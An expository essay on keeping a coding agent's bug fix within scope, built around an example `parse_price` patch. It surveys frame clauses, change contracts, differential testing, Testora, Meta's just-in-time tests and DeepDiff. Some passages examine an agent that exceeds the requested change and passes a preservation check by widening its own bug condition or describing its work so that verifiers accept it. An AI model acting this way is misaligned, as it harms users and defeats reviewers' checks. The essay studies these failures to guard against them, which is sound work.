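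Many specification languages now have a frame clause, which lists everything a procedure may change. In a proposed Eiffel syntax, adding `only balance` to the postcondition of `deposit` means that every other property must keep its old value. Dafny uses the keyword `modifies`, and JML, a specification language for Java, uses `assignable`. With such a clause, a specification that doesn't mention the branch still requires it to stay the same.

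Borgida and colleagues also proposed working backwards from a change. For each property, the specification lists the procedures that could explain a change in it, and a change that none of them explains is an error. A reviewer can check a patch in the same way, by asking which part of the request explains each difference in behaviour.

Writing frame clauses is tedious, so Rivera and Meyer built a tool that derives them from the code. It reconstructed all 169 handwritten clauses of an 8,000-line library in about 25 seconds. That helps people prove facts about existing code, but a clause derived from the code can't show that the code changes too much. If `deposit` moved the account, the tool would list `branch` among what `deposit` may change. Rivera and Meyer discuss this kind of objection under the name "Assertion Inference Paradox".

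### The fix and preservation properties

A frame clause for stored data would not have helped the shop. `parse_price` changes no stored data, so its clause would be empty, and both the old version and the agent's version satisfy an empty clause.

The idea applies to code if we replace the account before and after a deposit with the program before and after a patch. A patch can change the program's outcome for any input, so its frame clause has to list the inputs whose outcomes are allowed to change.

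Amazon's coding agent Kiro has a bug-fixing workflow based on such a list. Kiro's *The bug fix paradox* calls the list the bug condition, C, which is true of exactly those inputs that trigger the bug. A postcondition, P, defines a correct outcome for them. If p is the old program and p′ the new one, the patch must have two properties:

- **Fix:** for every input x where C holds, p′(x) satisfies P.
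- **Preservation:** for every input x where C does not hold, p′(x) = p(x).

P is needed because an agent could otherwise stop a crash by catching the error and discarding it. Kiro also states both properties in plain language for the user. The template in Kiro's *Bugfix specs* has a heading for unchanged behaviour, with sentences of the form "WHEN [condition] THEN the system SHALL CONTINUE TO [existing behavior]".

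The post applies the method to a crash in a small tree structure and a memory leak in RocketMQ, a messaging system, each fixed with one line. In RocketMQ, preservation was harder to check than the fix because the same code has five paths and also handles other types of event. The post reports no success rate for the workflow, so these two examples don't show how often it keeps an agent within C. Kiro also acknowledges that performance and race conditions (where the result depends on the timing of concurrent operations) are difficult to express as properties of this kind.

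*From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (2026) defines a safe update in nearly the same way, but also requires the syntax of unaffected code to stay the same. In its formula, old and new outputs must be identical for every input outside R, where R is the change request. But a request is text, and most of the difficulty is in turning it into a set of inputs, which someone has to do before the formula can apply.

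For `parse_price`, we can let C be "the string has correctly placed thousands commas" and let P require the result to be the number without the commas. The fix and preservation properties together then amount to S*, the specification that covers every string and keeps the old outcome wherever the request doesn't specify a change. The agent's patch satisfies the fix property but violates preservation on "-5", "abc12", the empty string and "1.200,00".

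This result depends heavily on C. Suppose someone had described the bug as "`parse_price` rejects strings it should accept", and the agent had taken C to cover every string that the old function rejected. Preservation would then apply only to the plain prices, and the agent's patch would satisfy it because it handles those as before. The larger C is, the less preservation requires, so an agent that assumes a broader task can satisfy preservation by writing that assumption into C. Kiro lets the agent propose C but shows it to the user before writing any code or tests.

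In *AutoFraming* (2026), a language model writes contracts with frame conditions for C code, and the analysis tool Frama-C tries to verify them. If verification fails, the model may revise the contract, but it may not delete or weaken a frame condition. Each revision must also complete at least one outstanding proof without undoing a finished one. Otherwise, the model could satisfy the verifier by allowing the code to change more. A coding agent that can revise C after seeing a preservation test fail could pass the test in the same way.

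### The minimal patch

One might expect a cautious agent to avoid all this by changing as little as possible. The smallest obvious repair to `parse_price` adds one line to the old function:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    text = text.replace(",", "")
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[0-9]+(\.[0-9]+)?", text):
        raise ValueError("not a price: " + text)
    return float(text)
```

This version still raises an error on "-5", "abc12" and the empty string. But it turns "1.200,00" into "1.20000", which passes the old check and becomes 1.2. Of the eight inputs in the table, it breaks preservation only on that one, but it also does so on strings outside the table. For example, a supplier who writes twelve and a half euros as "12,50" used to get an error and now gets a price of 1,250.

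An agent could have written this patch without assuming a broader task, by working to exactly S⁺ (the request plus the existing tests) and choosing the simplest code that satisfies it. The new outcome for "1.200,00" would then be an unplanned by-product of that code. So a patch can make unrequested changes even when the agent has not broadened the task. The results about sound tests still apply, because the patch conforms to S⁺.

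A fix with both properties needs one more condition:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    if re.fullmatch(r"[0-9]{1,3}(,[0-9]{3})+(\.[0-9]+)?", text):
        text = text.replace(",", "")
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[0-9]+(\.[0-9]+)?", text):
        raise ValueError("not a price: " + text)
    return float(text)
```

The first `if` is C written as code. Whenever C is false, the function does exactly what it did before, so preservation holds for every string, not just those in the table.

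This fix is longer than the minimal patch, which shows why the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effects. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, in its "High" setting, made over four times as much excess change to the code as Claude Opus 4.7. Measuring excess change helps find rewrites that are tedious to review. But if the one-line patch were treated as the smallest sufficient repair, the extra condition would count as excess.

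Instructions about scope have the same weakness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that several state the default in their standing instructions. Claude Code's prompt includes an instruction not to add features, refactor or make "improvements" beyond the request, and Mistral Vibe's includes "Don't touch what wasn't asked". The agent Pi has no such rule by design and leaves the matter to users' own instructions. An agent that wrote the one-line patch would have obeyed these prompts, because it added no feature and touched only the function the user named.

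A list of files the agent may edit would not help either, since the fault is in the file that has to change. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) similarly notes that giving an agent more context doesn't specify what it may do with that context. For example, an agent may need to read the code behind a web address to understand how it works, even though the address has to stay the same.

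### Change contracts

The idea of specifying a change relative to the old version predates coding agents. In *Expressing and Checking Intended Changes via Software Change Contracts*, Yi, Qi and colleagues (2013) extended JML so that a developer could write down only what should change. A change contract can relate the new output to the old one, as in "whenever out > 0 holds, out′ == out + 1", where out is the old version's output and out′ is the new version's. An ordinary contract would have to describe the new output in full, even if most of it stayed the same.

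If `parse_price` were a Java method, its change contract could look like this:

```
/*@ changed_behavior
  @ requires hasThousandsCommas(text);
  @ when_signaled (IllegalArgumentException e) true;
  @ signals (IllegalArgumentException e) false;
  @ ensures \result == valueWithoutCommas(text);
  @*/
double parsePrice(String text);
```

In words, if the string has thousands commas and the old version raised the error, the new version must not raise it and must return the right number. The contract doesn't mention "-5". Under the formal rule, a program can violate the contract only on inputs where the contract calls for a change. But *Software Change Contracts* (2014), a longer version of the paper, adds that the contract implicitly requires the old result everywhere else, so a difference there indicates a regression. A developer can also make this requirement explicit with a `preserves_when`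 clause.

Kiro's preservation property makes this implicit requirement a condition that every patch must meet. Change contracts are more flexible in that they can select the cases to change by the old program's output. Yi and colleagues give the example of a contract stating that wherever the old method raised a certain error, the new one should not. This is close to how people report bugs, and it saves the developer from working out which inputs cause the error.

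That convenience would be dangerous for `parse_price`. The old function raised the same error on "1,200" and "-5", so a contract that described the bug only by its symptom would require both errors to disappear. The agent's patch would satisfy that contract, but the narrower fix would violate it. The `requires` line prevents this, but whoever writes it has to know which errors are wrong.

The evidence that people can use change contracts is encouraging but limited. After one tutorial, 16 final-year students answered 13 questions about reading, applying and writing them, and 92% of their answers were correct. In the writing questions, however, the students were given a description of the intended change to translate into a contract, so they didn't have to work out what a user had left unsaid.

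Yi and colleagues also wrote contracts for ten changes to Ant, a tool for building Java programs, and their checker detected violations in all four changes they knew to be faulty. The checker generated tests only for cases where the contract called for a change, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would catch damage elsewhere.

### Necessary side effects

A strict rule against other changes can forbid changes that the user must accept. Before the fix, a row with the price "1,200" went to the clerk. Any successful fix sends that row to the catalogue instead, which also shortens the clerk's queue, an effect that nobody asked for but that follows from the request.

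John McCarthy's working notes, preserved in the archive SAILDART (1980), distinguish two rules about change. In STRIPS, an early planning system, "nothing changes except what is said to change". Under circumscription, a form of reasoning that McCarthy developed, nothing changes except what one can show to change. If the request mentions only `parse_price`, the shorter queue violates the STRIPS rule but not the circumscription rule.

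For patches, we can call a side effect necessary if every patch that meets the request has it. The shorter queue is necessary in this sense, provided that the import job itself stays the same. The price of 1.2 for "1.200,00" is not, because the narrower fix meets the request without it.

For a function like `parse_price`, the fix and preservation properties apply to different inputs, so they can never conflict. A programmer can always write "if C holds, do the new thing; otherwise do the old thing". Conflicts arise when C describes the inputs of one function but the user cares about a larger system. C then has to describe the larger system's inputs, such as price lists that contain a row with thousands commas.

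Changing an interface can also make old and new behavior hard to compare. Yi and colleagues describe a method in Ant, `findFile`, that gained a parameter for case sensitivity. Because the two versions take different inputs, "the same outcome for the same input" has no meaning until someone decides how to match the inputs. In this case, the contract requires the method to find the same file as before when the new parameter is true.

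Exact preservation also makes code harder to maintain. If every fix adds a branch for its own C and leaves the rest alone, a function gradually becomes a list of exceptions. A developer might reasonably prefer to reorganise the code and accept a few changes in odd cases. The user may well agree, but the agent can't infer that from a complaint about commas.

### Old behaviour that is wrong

Old code often mishandles some inputs outside C, which Kiro describes as those "where behavior is correct". For example, the old `parse_price` returns 1.2 for "1.200", which a German supplier would use for twelve hundred. The string has no commas, so C doesn't hold, and preservation requires the new version to return the same wrong value.

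Leaving other behaviour unchanged is easier to defend if doing so doesn't imply that the behaviour is correct. The user asked for one change and gave no instruction about others. The agent may be wrong about "1.200", since a British supplier could write the same string for a price of one pound twenty. It also doesn't know what other code depends on the mistake. For example, the shop may multiply one German supplier's prices by a thousand after import. The agent can leave the behaviour alone and report what it noticed, which is little trouble for the user and keeps the decision open.

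The default is weaker when two wrong outcomes have the same cause. A user who reports one symptom of a fault usually wants the whole fault fixed, and an agent that fixed only that symptom would be unhelpful. "-1,200" is a borderline case because the old function rejects it for both its comma and its minus sign, and the user complained only about the comma. With C as defined here, "-1,200" still produces an error.

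### Users who depend on accidents

Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that if an interface has enough users, somebody will come to depend on each of its observable behaviours, regardless of what is documented. The shop's import job is a mild example, because it depends on `parse_price` raising an error on a supplier's credit, which nobody may ever have promised. Mistral Vibe's prompt includes a practical version of this warning: "Redundant-looking code may be load-bearing."

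The law supports the default of no change, because neither the agent nor the user can list all the behaviour that someone relies on. It also makes the default impossible to satisfy if "observable" includes everything. For example, the narrower fix runs an extra check on each string, so it takes slightly longer, which could in principle affect a program with a very tight time limit.

So we have to decide what counts as an outcome before we can say whether a patch preserves behaviour. The one-line patch preserves the behaviour for "-1,200" if only the type of error counts, but not if the message counts too. The patched code deletes the comma before composing the message, so "not a price: -1,200" becomes "not a price: -1200". A script that takes the price from the message and searches for it in the supplier's file would no longer find the row. The narrower fix leaves the message unchanged.

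Sometimes developers want to discourage such dependence. The designers of the Go language, for instance, deliberately vary the order in which a program visits the entries of a map so that programmers don't rely on it. Requiring the same order before and after a patch would protect an order the designers chose not to guarantee.

### The same default in alignment research

Researchers who study how to make AI systems act on human intentions have tried to give agents a similar default. A robot that has to carry a box across a room may knock over a vase if its reward depends only on moving the box. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows with the number of states that are harder to reach than they would be from a baseline state. Breaking the vase is penalized because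 no later action can restore the states with an intact vase.

The choice of baseline can give the agent bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. If it is the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, the agent may complete its task and then undo the benefits. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed without the agent. They avoid this particular result by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

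A patch has a more convenient baseline because we can keep the old program and run it on any input. But a preservation rule that is too broad could still produce the second kind of behaviour. For example, an agent told to keep the clerk's queue exactly as it was could repair `parse_price` and then make the import job set aside every row with a thousands comma.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) treats the existing state of the world as evidence of what people want. If a vase stands intact where people often walk, they have probably been taking care to avoid it. The paper's algorithm infers which preferences would have led a person to leave the world this way. The inferred preferences can permit some effects that a general penalty on side effects would discourage, such as using up batteries to keep a toy train running. But the algorithm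 can't infer whether people care about a vase so far out of the way that nobody would have broken it anyway.

Existing code, too, is better evidence of what people want in some places than in others. Somebody wrote the check in `parse_price`, and the import job has a queue for the rows that fail it, so the shop probably wants to catch bad prices. The result of 1.2 for "1.200" is weaker evidence, like the distant vase, if no supplier has ever sent that string.

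## Comparing the program before and after the change

A tester can find out which outcomes the patch changed before anyone decides which old ones the shop wanted to keep. The old version of `parse_price` is still in the project's history, so the tester can run both versions on the same string and compare the results. The tester doesn't need to know the right price for "-5", because the new result is compared with the old one.

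The two versions of the program behave differently on six of the eight inputs in the table. The user asked for the changes in how it handles "1,200" and "12,500.75", but not for those affecting "-5", "abc12", the empty string and "1.200,00". In all six cases the program gave an error before the change and gives a number after it, so the results alone don't show which changes the user requested.

### Differential testing

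Researchers call this method differential testing. They have used it on successive versions of one program and on independently written programs that should do the same job, such as two compilers. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) describes the regression oracle, which requires every change to preserve the previous version's behaviour. Applied strictly, it would reject any successful bug fix.

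Comparing the program before and after the change reveals changes that no sound test of the request can, such as the one to "-5". But a difference from the old outcome doesn't prove that the change is a fault.

The tester still has to choose inputs, and some changes are much easier to find than others. Most random strings with a digit in them raised an error in the old `parse_price` but give a number in the agent's version, so even careless testing would expose that patch. The one-line patch that deletes all commas first is harder to catch because it makes unrequested changes only on strings such as "12,50", which would be valid prices without their misplaced commas. A random generator would rarely produce one, so the tester has to choose inputs that exercise the changed code.

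### Proving that two versions agree

Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman developed regression verification, a method that tries to prove that two versions of a program are equivalent for every input. According to *Program Equivalence for Assisted Grading of Functional Programs* (2020), the method turns loops into recursive functions, matches the recursive calls in the two versions, and replaces the matched calls with an uninterpreted function, whose only known property is that equal arguments give equal results.

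Suppose the shop has a function that adds up a list of prices. The old version computes the first price plus the total of the rest, and the new version computes the total of the rest plus the first price. The prover assumes that both versions give the same total for the rest of the list. It then only has to show that a + b equals b + a, which involves no recursion.

*Verifying Procedural Programs via Constrained Rewriting Induction* (2014) distinguishes two results such a proof can establish. Partial equivalence means the two versions give the same output for the same input whenever both finish. Total equivalence also requires both to finish on every input. Godlin and Strichman's original rule proves partial equivalence, and their later version splits the proof into smaller parts based on which functions call which.

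No tool can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. For any program q, we can write a version of `parse_price` that, when it receives "1200", runs q first, discards q's output and then continues as before. This version is totally equivalent to the old one exactly when q stops. A tool that could always decide total equivalence could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. If the new version instead returns 7 after running q, the same argument rules out a general test for partial equivalence. In practice, a prover may find a proof, find an input on which the versions differ, or stop without an answer.

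Particular cases can still be easy to prove. The preservation property of the narrower fix is one example, because that fix runs the old code unchanged on every string without correctly placed thousands commas. Preservation is also more useful to prove than full equivalence, since a bug fix has to change some of the program's behavior.

In 2013, Shuvendu Lahiri and colleagues proposed a weaker check called differential assertion checking. Sarker and Lahiri explain in *DEEPDIFF* (2026) that such methods verify that a change doesn't break assertions in the program. Suppose the import job asserts that every price is greater than zero. The old `parse_price` raised an error on the empty string before the job reached the assertion, but the agent's version returns 0, which violates it, so the check reports a regression. The check doesn't report "0", which also violated the assertion before the change.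 It also misses "-5", because the agent's version returns 5, which satisfies the assertion.

Work on such proofs continues. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026), for example, uses contracts that a language model infers. But even with a complete proof about `parse_price`, someone would still have to decide which differences between the old and new versions the user wanted.

### Testora

*Testora* (2025) presents a tool of the same name that tries to make this decision from the text accompanying a patch. For each pull request, Testora works in three steps:

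1. A language model generates up to 40 tests aimed at the functions that the pull request modifies.
2. Testora runs the tests on the old and new code. If the outputs differ, it simplifies the test and repeats it to exclude unstable results.
3. A language model classifies each remaining difference as intended or unintended.

For the last step, the model receives the pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion. It also sees the code change, the test, both outputs and the documentation of the functions that the test calls. It then answers five questions:

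- Is the difference noteworthy, or is it minor, such as a reworded error message?
- Is it probably due to randomness?
- Does the test use only the project's public functions?
- Are its inputs legal according to the documentation?
- Does the new output match what the developer intended?

Testora reports a difference only if the model considers it noteworthy, repeatable, reachable through public functions with legal inputs, and unintended. These conditions prevent many pointless reports, but they could also hide the damage at the shop. If `parse_price` is documented as accepting digits with an optional decimal point, then "-5" is an illegal input, and Testora would not report the difference even if the developer did not intend it. The import job depended on how `parse_price` handled such illegal inputs.

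Testora's evaluation covered pull requests from four Python libraries: Keras, marshmallow, pandas and SciPy. Testora found 19 regressions that the developers hadn't noticed when they merged the changes. The developers had already fixed six of these, so only the other 13 were reported. They confirmed 11 of those and fixed 9. One regression came from a Keras change meant only to make a function faster. The function picks out the highest probabilities, and the new code treated "not a number" as a high one.

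Of the 30 unintended changes that Testora found and inspection confirmed, 11 fixed a bug by coincidence. In pandas, for instance, a pull request intended to speed up grouping also removed an error that occurred when a column contained missing values. A rule to undo every unintended change would have restored those bugs.

The evaluation tested the classifier on 164 hand-labelled differences, 139 intended and 25 unintended. With GPT-4o mini, the classifier flagged 60% of the unintended differences, and 58% of the differences it flagged were in fact unintended. That is about 15 correct reports, 11 false alarms and 10 missed cases. When the model answered only whether a difference was intended, it flagged 91% of the unintended ones, but only 24% of its reports were correct, which means more than 70 false alarms.

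These rates apply only to differences that the generated tests exposed. In a separate run on 1,274 merged pull requests, Testora skipped 749, including those that changed only documentation or tests, and found a difference in 100 of the other 525. It may have missed differences in the rest, because between a fifth and a half of the generated tests never ran a changed line, depending on the project.

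Testora took 12.3 minutes on average to check a pull request, mostly to build the project and run the tests, and cost $0.003 in model fees. At that price, a project could afford a much stronger model. *PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to turn the text accompanying a patch into an explicit oracle. In that paper's comparison, PatchGuru found 24 bugs with a precision of 0.62, and Testora found 7 with a precision of 0.32. PatchGuru took 8.9 minutes and cost $0.07 per pull request. Testora's precision was much lower in this comparison than in its own evaluation, so neither figure is likely to hold for every project.

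### Just-in-time tests at Meta

When an engineer submits a code change, Meta generates tests for it and looks for ones that fail, which Harman and colleagues call catching tests. Any failure on the new code is a weak catch, and it is a strong catch only if the test should fail. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two workflows for finding tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new.

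For every change, the first workflow, "dodgy diff", tells a language model that the new code is a deliberately broken version of the old code and has it write tests that distinguish the two. For `parse_price`, such a test could just as easily require an error for "1,200" as for "-5".

In the second workflow, a language model infers the intention of the change from the code, title and summary. The model then lists ways an attempt to carry out this intention could go wrong. For each risk, it adds the corresponding fault to a copy of the old program and writes a test that the old program passes and the faulty copy fails. Finally, the workflow runs these tests on the engineer's actual change.

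For the comma fix, the model might list the risk that minus signs disappear. It would then add that fault to the old `parse_price` and write a test that requires an error for "-5". The agent's patch would fail this test, producing a weak catch unrelated to the requested comma fix.

| | Every change suspect | Intention inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Tests generated | 1,621 | 811 |
| Weak catches | 41 (2.5%) | 52 (6.4%) |
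| Changes with at least one weak catch | 26 of 654 (4.0%) | 49 of 617 (7.9%) |

Inferring the intention therefore nearly doubled the share of changes with a weak catch and used about half as many tests. But the table counts test failures before anyone has checked them, so it doesn't show which workflow finds more bugs.

Most weak catches are false alarms. To filter them, Meta uses hand-written rules and a group of language models that judge whether each failure is unexpected. One rule raises the score if the engineer meant only to reorganise the code, because such a change shouldn't alter behaviour. Another treats a failure as a false alarm if the test depends on how often one function calls another. On 600 weak catches, the models reduced human review by about 70%. They were right about more than 98% of the failures they dismissed, but Becker and colleagues point out that almost all the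 failures were false alarms, so a filter that dismissed everything would have scored well too.

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team contacted engineers about 41 candidates. The engineers confirmed eight (19.5%) as bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures in production. People had already selected these candidates, which came from changes that another system had flagged as high-risk.

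The 33 false alarms took little of the engineers' time, because the team first described the changed behaviour in a chat message and asked if it was expected. In the shop example, the team would have told the user that `parse_price("-5")` used to raise an error and now returns 5. Engineers dismissed intended changes within a few minutes, and had to look at the test code only if the behaviour surprised them.

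### DeepDiff for security patches

For security patches, it is simpler to decide which behaviour may change. If an input crashes the old program, the patch should stop the crash. For any other input, the patch should normally not change the outcome. Sarker and Lahiri built DeepDiff to check that outcomes stay the same for inputs that didn't crash the old program.

One of their examples comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The program converted a name to a number and used it as a position in an array without checking that the position existed. An incorrect patch reversed a condition and so rejected every valid name. The crash disappeared and the project's tests passed, but the program no longer created files it had created before.

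To find such changes, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 reads both versions without executing them and proposes inputs that should make them behave differently. A second agent turns these proposals into concrete inputs. DeepDiff discards the inputs that crash the old version, runs both versions on the rest, and compares the values that the affected function writes to its variables. It ignores differences in memory addresses and in the order of the writes.

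Sarker and Lahiri tested this on 385 patches that stopped the reported crash. The developers' own patches and equivalents made up 134 of them, and the other 251 were incorrect patches made by altering the developers' versions. Running the patched program on the generated inputs and looking only for build failures or new crashes exposed 6% of the incorrect patches. Comparing the patched program with the old one exposed 64%, but also flagged 18% of the correct patches. Agents' real mistakes may be harder or easier to find than these artificial ones.

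When the agent judged the code without running it, it caught 79% of the incorrect patches, with 19% false alarms. Both approaches struggled with correct patches that change more than the crash. In another OpenSC function, when a status code was zero, the old code used memory it had already released. The developers' fix stopped this, but also made the function return an error for negative codes, where the old version had carried on. DeepDiff flags the fix because behaviour changed on inputs that didn't crash. Sarker and Lahiri attribute only 29% of the false alarms to limitations of the comparison, and recommend treating each report as a signal for a developer to review.

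Nobody wants a program to crash, so a crash is a good guide to what should change, but the errors in `parse_price` are not, because the shop wanted to remove only some of them. If we count these errors as crashes, DeepDiff's rule compares only the plain prices "1200" and "12.50", and the agent's patch passes. If we count them as ordinary outcomes, the rule flags all six differences, including the two the user requested.

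### When the agent writes the description

Testora and Meta's second workflow overcome this difficulty by consulting a description of the change. But an agent that submits a patch often writes the description too. Suppose it titles its pull request "Make price parsing lenient". This title accurately describes S′, the specification the agent assumed, and it makes all four unrequested changes look intended, since each replaces an error with a number. A careful classifier might still flag 1.2 as a strange reading of "1.200,00", but it would have no reason to flag the removal of the error.

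The comparison still finds the differences, but the classification fails because it checks the patch against the agent's own account of the task. If that account states S′ correctly and the patch conforms to S′, the two will agree, just as the patch would pass tests that the agent wrote for S′.

*Testora* treats the text of a pull request as a record of the developer's intention, which is reasonable if the author of the text also decided what the program should do. Its listed limitations cover the complexity of changes and the choice of projects, models and programming language, but not the possibility that the author misunderstood someone else's request. Commit messages don't provide an independent check, because they have the same author as the description. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) advises agent builders to move beyond simply combining commit messages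 into a description, which suggests that the two often have the same content too.

Becker and colleagues acknowledge that inferring an intention is "inherently problematic". Their first version used only the code, title and summary, as a baseline for richer sources such as task descriptions and engineers' discussions. Removing the agent's title and summary would not make this baseline independent, because code that deletes every character except digits and points already suggests an intention to accept almost anything.

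Meta's process offers some protection because it sends its messages to people, including the change's author and reviewers. But the models that filter the failures also receive the inferred intention, so they could dismiss the changed result for "-5" before anyone sees it. The protection also depends on who answers the messages. Harman and colleagues suggest that, for practical purposes, the author of a pull request, a "person (or machine)", can decide whether a test's result is acceptable. An agent that set out to make parsing lenient would probably confirm that it expected `parse_price("-5")` to return 5.

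Agents' descriptions of their changes usually match the code, according to two studies. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found consistently high semantic similarity between the descriptions and the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a clear mismatch in 1.7%. Its automatic measure relies on simple signs, such as a description that mentions tests when no test file changed. The measure found only about 55% of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample, so the true rate may be higher.

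A low mismatch rate doesn't answer this objection, because "Make price parsing lenient" matches the patch. Testora is more likely to flag the extra change when the agent describes its work badly. Among 432 pull requests that Gong and colleagues labelled as partly or wholly inconsistent, 22% had descriptions that left out significant changes. If the agent had written only "Support thousands commas", the change to "-5" would have looked unintended. The accurate title, however, would alert a person who remembers the request that the agent had done more than they asked.

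Giving the classifier the user's complaint in place of the agent's title would alter the likely verdicts as follows.

| Input | Change | Judged by the agent's title | Judged by the user's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1,200" | error to 1200 | intended | intended |
| "12,500.75" | error to 12500.75 | intended | intended |
| "-5" | error to 5 | intended | not mentioned |
| "abc12" | error to 12 | intended | not mentioned |
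| "" (empty) | error to 0 | intended | not mentioned |
| "1.200,00" | error to 1.2 | intended, but an odd value | unclear |

For this to work, the classifier must also give the complaint priority over anything the agent wrote in the patch, including comments and documentation changes. Otherwise, a new line saying that `parse_price` "accepts any text containing a number" could reintroduce the agent's account.

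A difference that the user didn't mention is also not necessarily unintended. Testora checks whether a difference matches the developer's intent, so a model that sees only the complaint has to infer whether the user wanted changes that the complaint doesn't mention. It could assume that the user wanted everything else to stay the same and report all four differences. That would reveal the damage at the shop, but it would also report each harmless improvement, like the 11 coincidental fixes that Testora found.

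## Where a check can get the user's intent from

A comparison can show that `parse_price("-5")` used to raise an error and now returns 5, but it can't show whether the shop wanted that change. We can't tell from the complaint about commas either, so a check of the patch needs another source of the user's intent. The available sources differ a lot in what they can provide.

### Why a specification is not the intent

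In *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separated what a customer wants from what a programmer has to build. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of course notes, gives their definitions:

- A requirement, R, is something the customer wants to be true in the world because of the program.
- Domain knowledge, K, is what is true in the world regardless of the program.
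- A specification, S, also expresses a wish, but one that a programmer can implement directly.

A specification S is adequate if the requirements R follow from S together with knowledge K of the environment, written K, S ⊢ R. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula in *A reference model for requirements engineering*. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) explains that a specification should let the implementer build the program without further knowledge of its environment. So if the specification's author got the environment wrong, a program can conform to S and still fail to meet R.

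*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives the example of a building that only authorised people may enter. A program can't detect who is authorised, so its specification mentions passwords instead. That works in an office where people keep their passwords to themselves. In a care home where residents share passwords because they can't remember them, the same program still conforms to its specification, but unauthorised people get in.

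For the shop, R might be that every price in the catalogue is the one the supplier meant, and that a person handles any row where the intended price is in doubt. K includes the fact that suppliers sometimes send credits, blanks and misplaced article codes. It also includes the fact that the import job publishes any number that `parse_price` returns, and sends the row to the clerk if the function raises an error. `parse_price` therefore marks a bad row for its caller by raising an error.

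S⁺, the request plus the existing tests, allows a program to return 5 for "-5". Given K, the job then publishes a price of 5, so R fails even though the program conforms to S⁺. S* also keeps the old outcome for every string without thousands commas, so it requires an error for "-5", and the row reaches the clerk. But even S* doesn't guarantee R, because it requires "1.200" to give 1.2, which puts a German supplier's 1,200-euro item on sale for 1.20 euros.

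S⁺ would have been enough with different domain knowledge. If every price came from a web form that accepted only plain prices and prices with proper commas, the four troublesome inputs would never reach the function, and the agent's patch would do no harm. So the agent lacked facts about the shop as much as a rule about negative numbers. It could have learned from code how the import job treats errors, but not what a supplier means by a minus sign.

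Easterbrook splits the question of whether a system serves its purpose into four: whether the program satisfies its specification, whether the specification satisfies the requirements given the domain knowledge, whether the developers found all the relevant requirements, and whether they found all the relevant facts about the domain. A sound test of the program against its specification can help answer only the first.

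### Intent formalization

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". He proposes to narrow it by automatically translating informal wishes into specifications that a computer can check. These range from single tests to complete descriptions of a program:

| Kind of specification | How a computer uses it | Possible example for `parse_price` |
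|---|---|---|
| Test | Runs the program on one input | "-5" raises an error |
| Code contract | Checks a condition whenever the program runs | A returned price is never negative |
| Logical contract | Tries to prove a condition for all inputs | Every string without thousands commas keeps its old outcome |
| Domain-specific language | Generates the program from the description | A grammar of all valid prices |

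The more complete specifications cover more inputs, but someone has to decide about each one. Whoever writes a grammar of valid prices would have to include "-5" or leave it out, and the notation would not help with that choice. The code contract in the table does not help either, because the agent's result of 5 satisfies it.

Lahiri's central claim is that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct. One of his examples is a request to remove duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Both readings are easy to formalize, and only the user knows which one is right.

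Correct pairs of inputs and outputs can still show that a specification is bad. A good specification should accept each pair and reject the same input with an altered output. Lahiri reports that this method exposed a flaw in a formal specification for finding the elements that two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The method needs correct pairs, however, and nobody has yet supplied one for "-5".

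Only the user can validate a specification, if "the user" means whoever can speak for the shop on the point in question. That may be several people, because the person who wrote the request may not know enough. The clerk knows about supplier credits, and a colleague may have written the import job.

### Asking the user

TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, uses proposed tests to find out what the user wants. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests for the same request. TiCoder runs the tests on the candidates, gives priority to tests on which the candidates disagree, and shows the user the top one. According to *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), the user answers that the test should pass, that it should fail, or that the outcome is undefined because the input breaks a precondition. In one variant, a user who rejects a test can also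 supply the right output. TiCoder then uses the answer to drop or re-rank candidates and tests.

For example, a user asks for code that finds the elements two lists share. TiCoder proposes a test in which the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 give 2, 2. The user rejects the test, which shows that the result shouldn't contain repeats, so TiCoder removes the candidate programs that keep them.

On short problems, a tool usually needs to ask the user only a few questions. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) reports that TiCoder proposed a test consistent with the user's intent within ten questions for 87.12% of the problems in one benchmark and 95.73% in another. On average, it needed 1.7 questions in the first and 1.5 in the second. Lahiri reports that in a later study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that participants judged correctly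 rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, so it doesn't show how well the method works in a large codebase.

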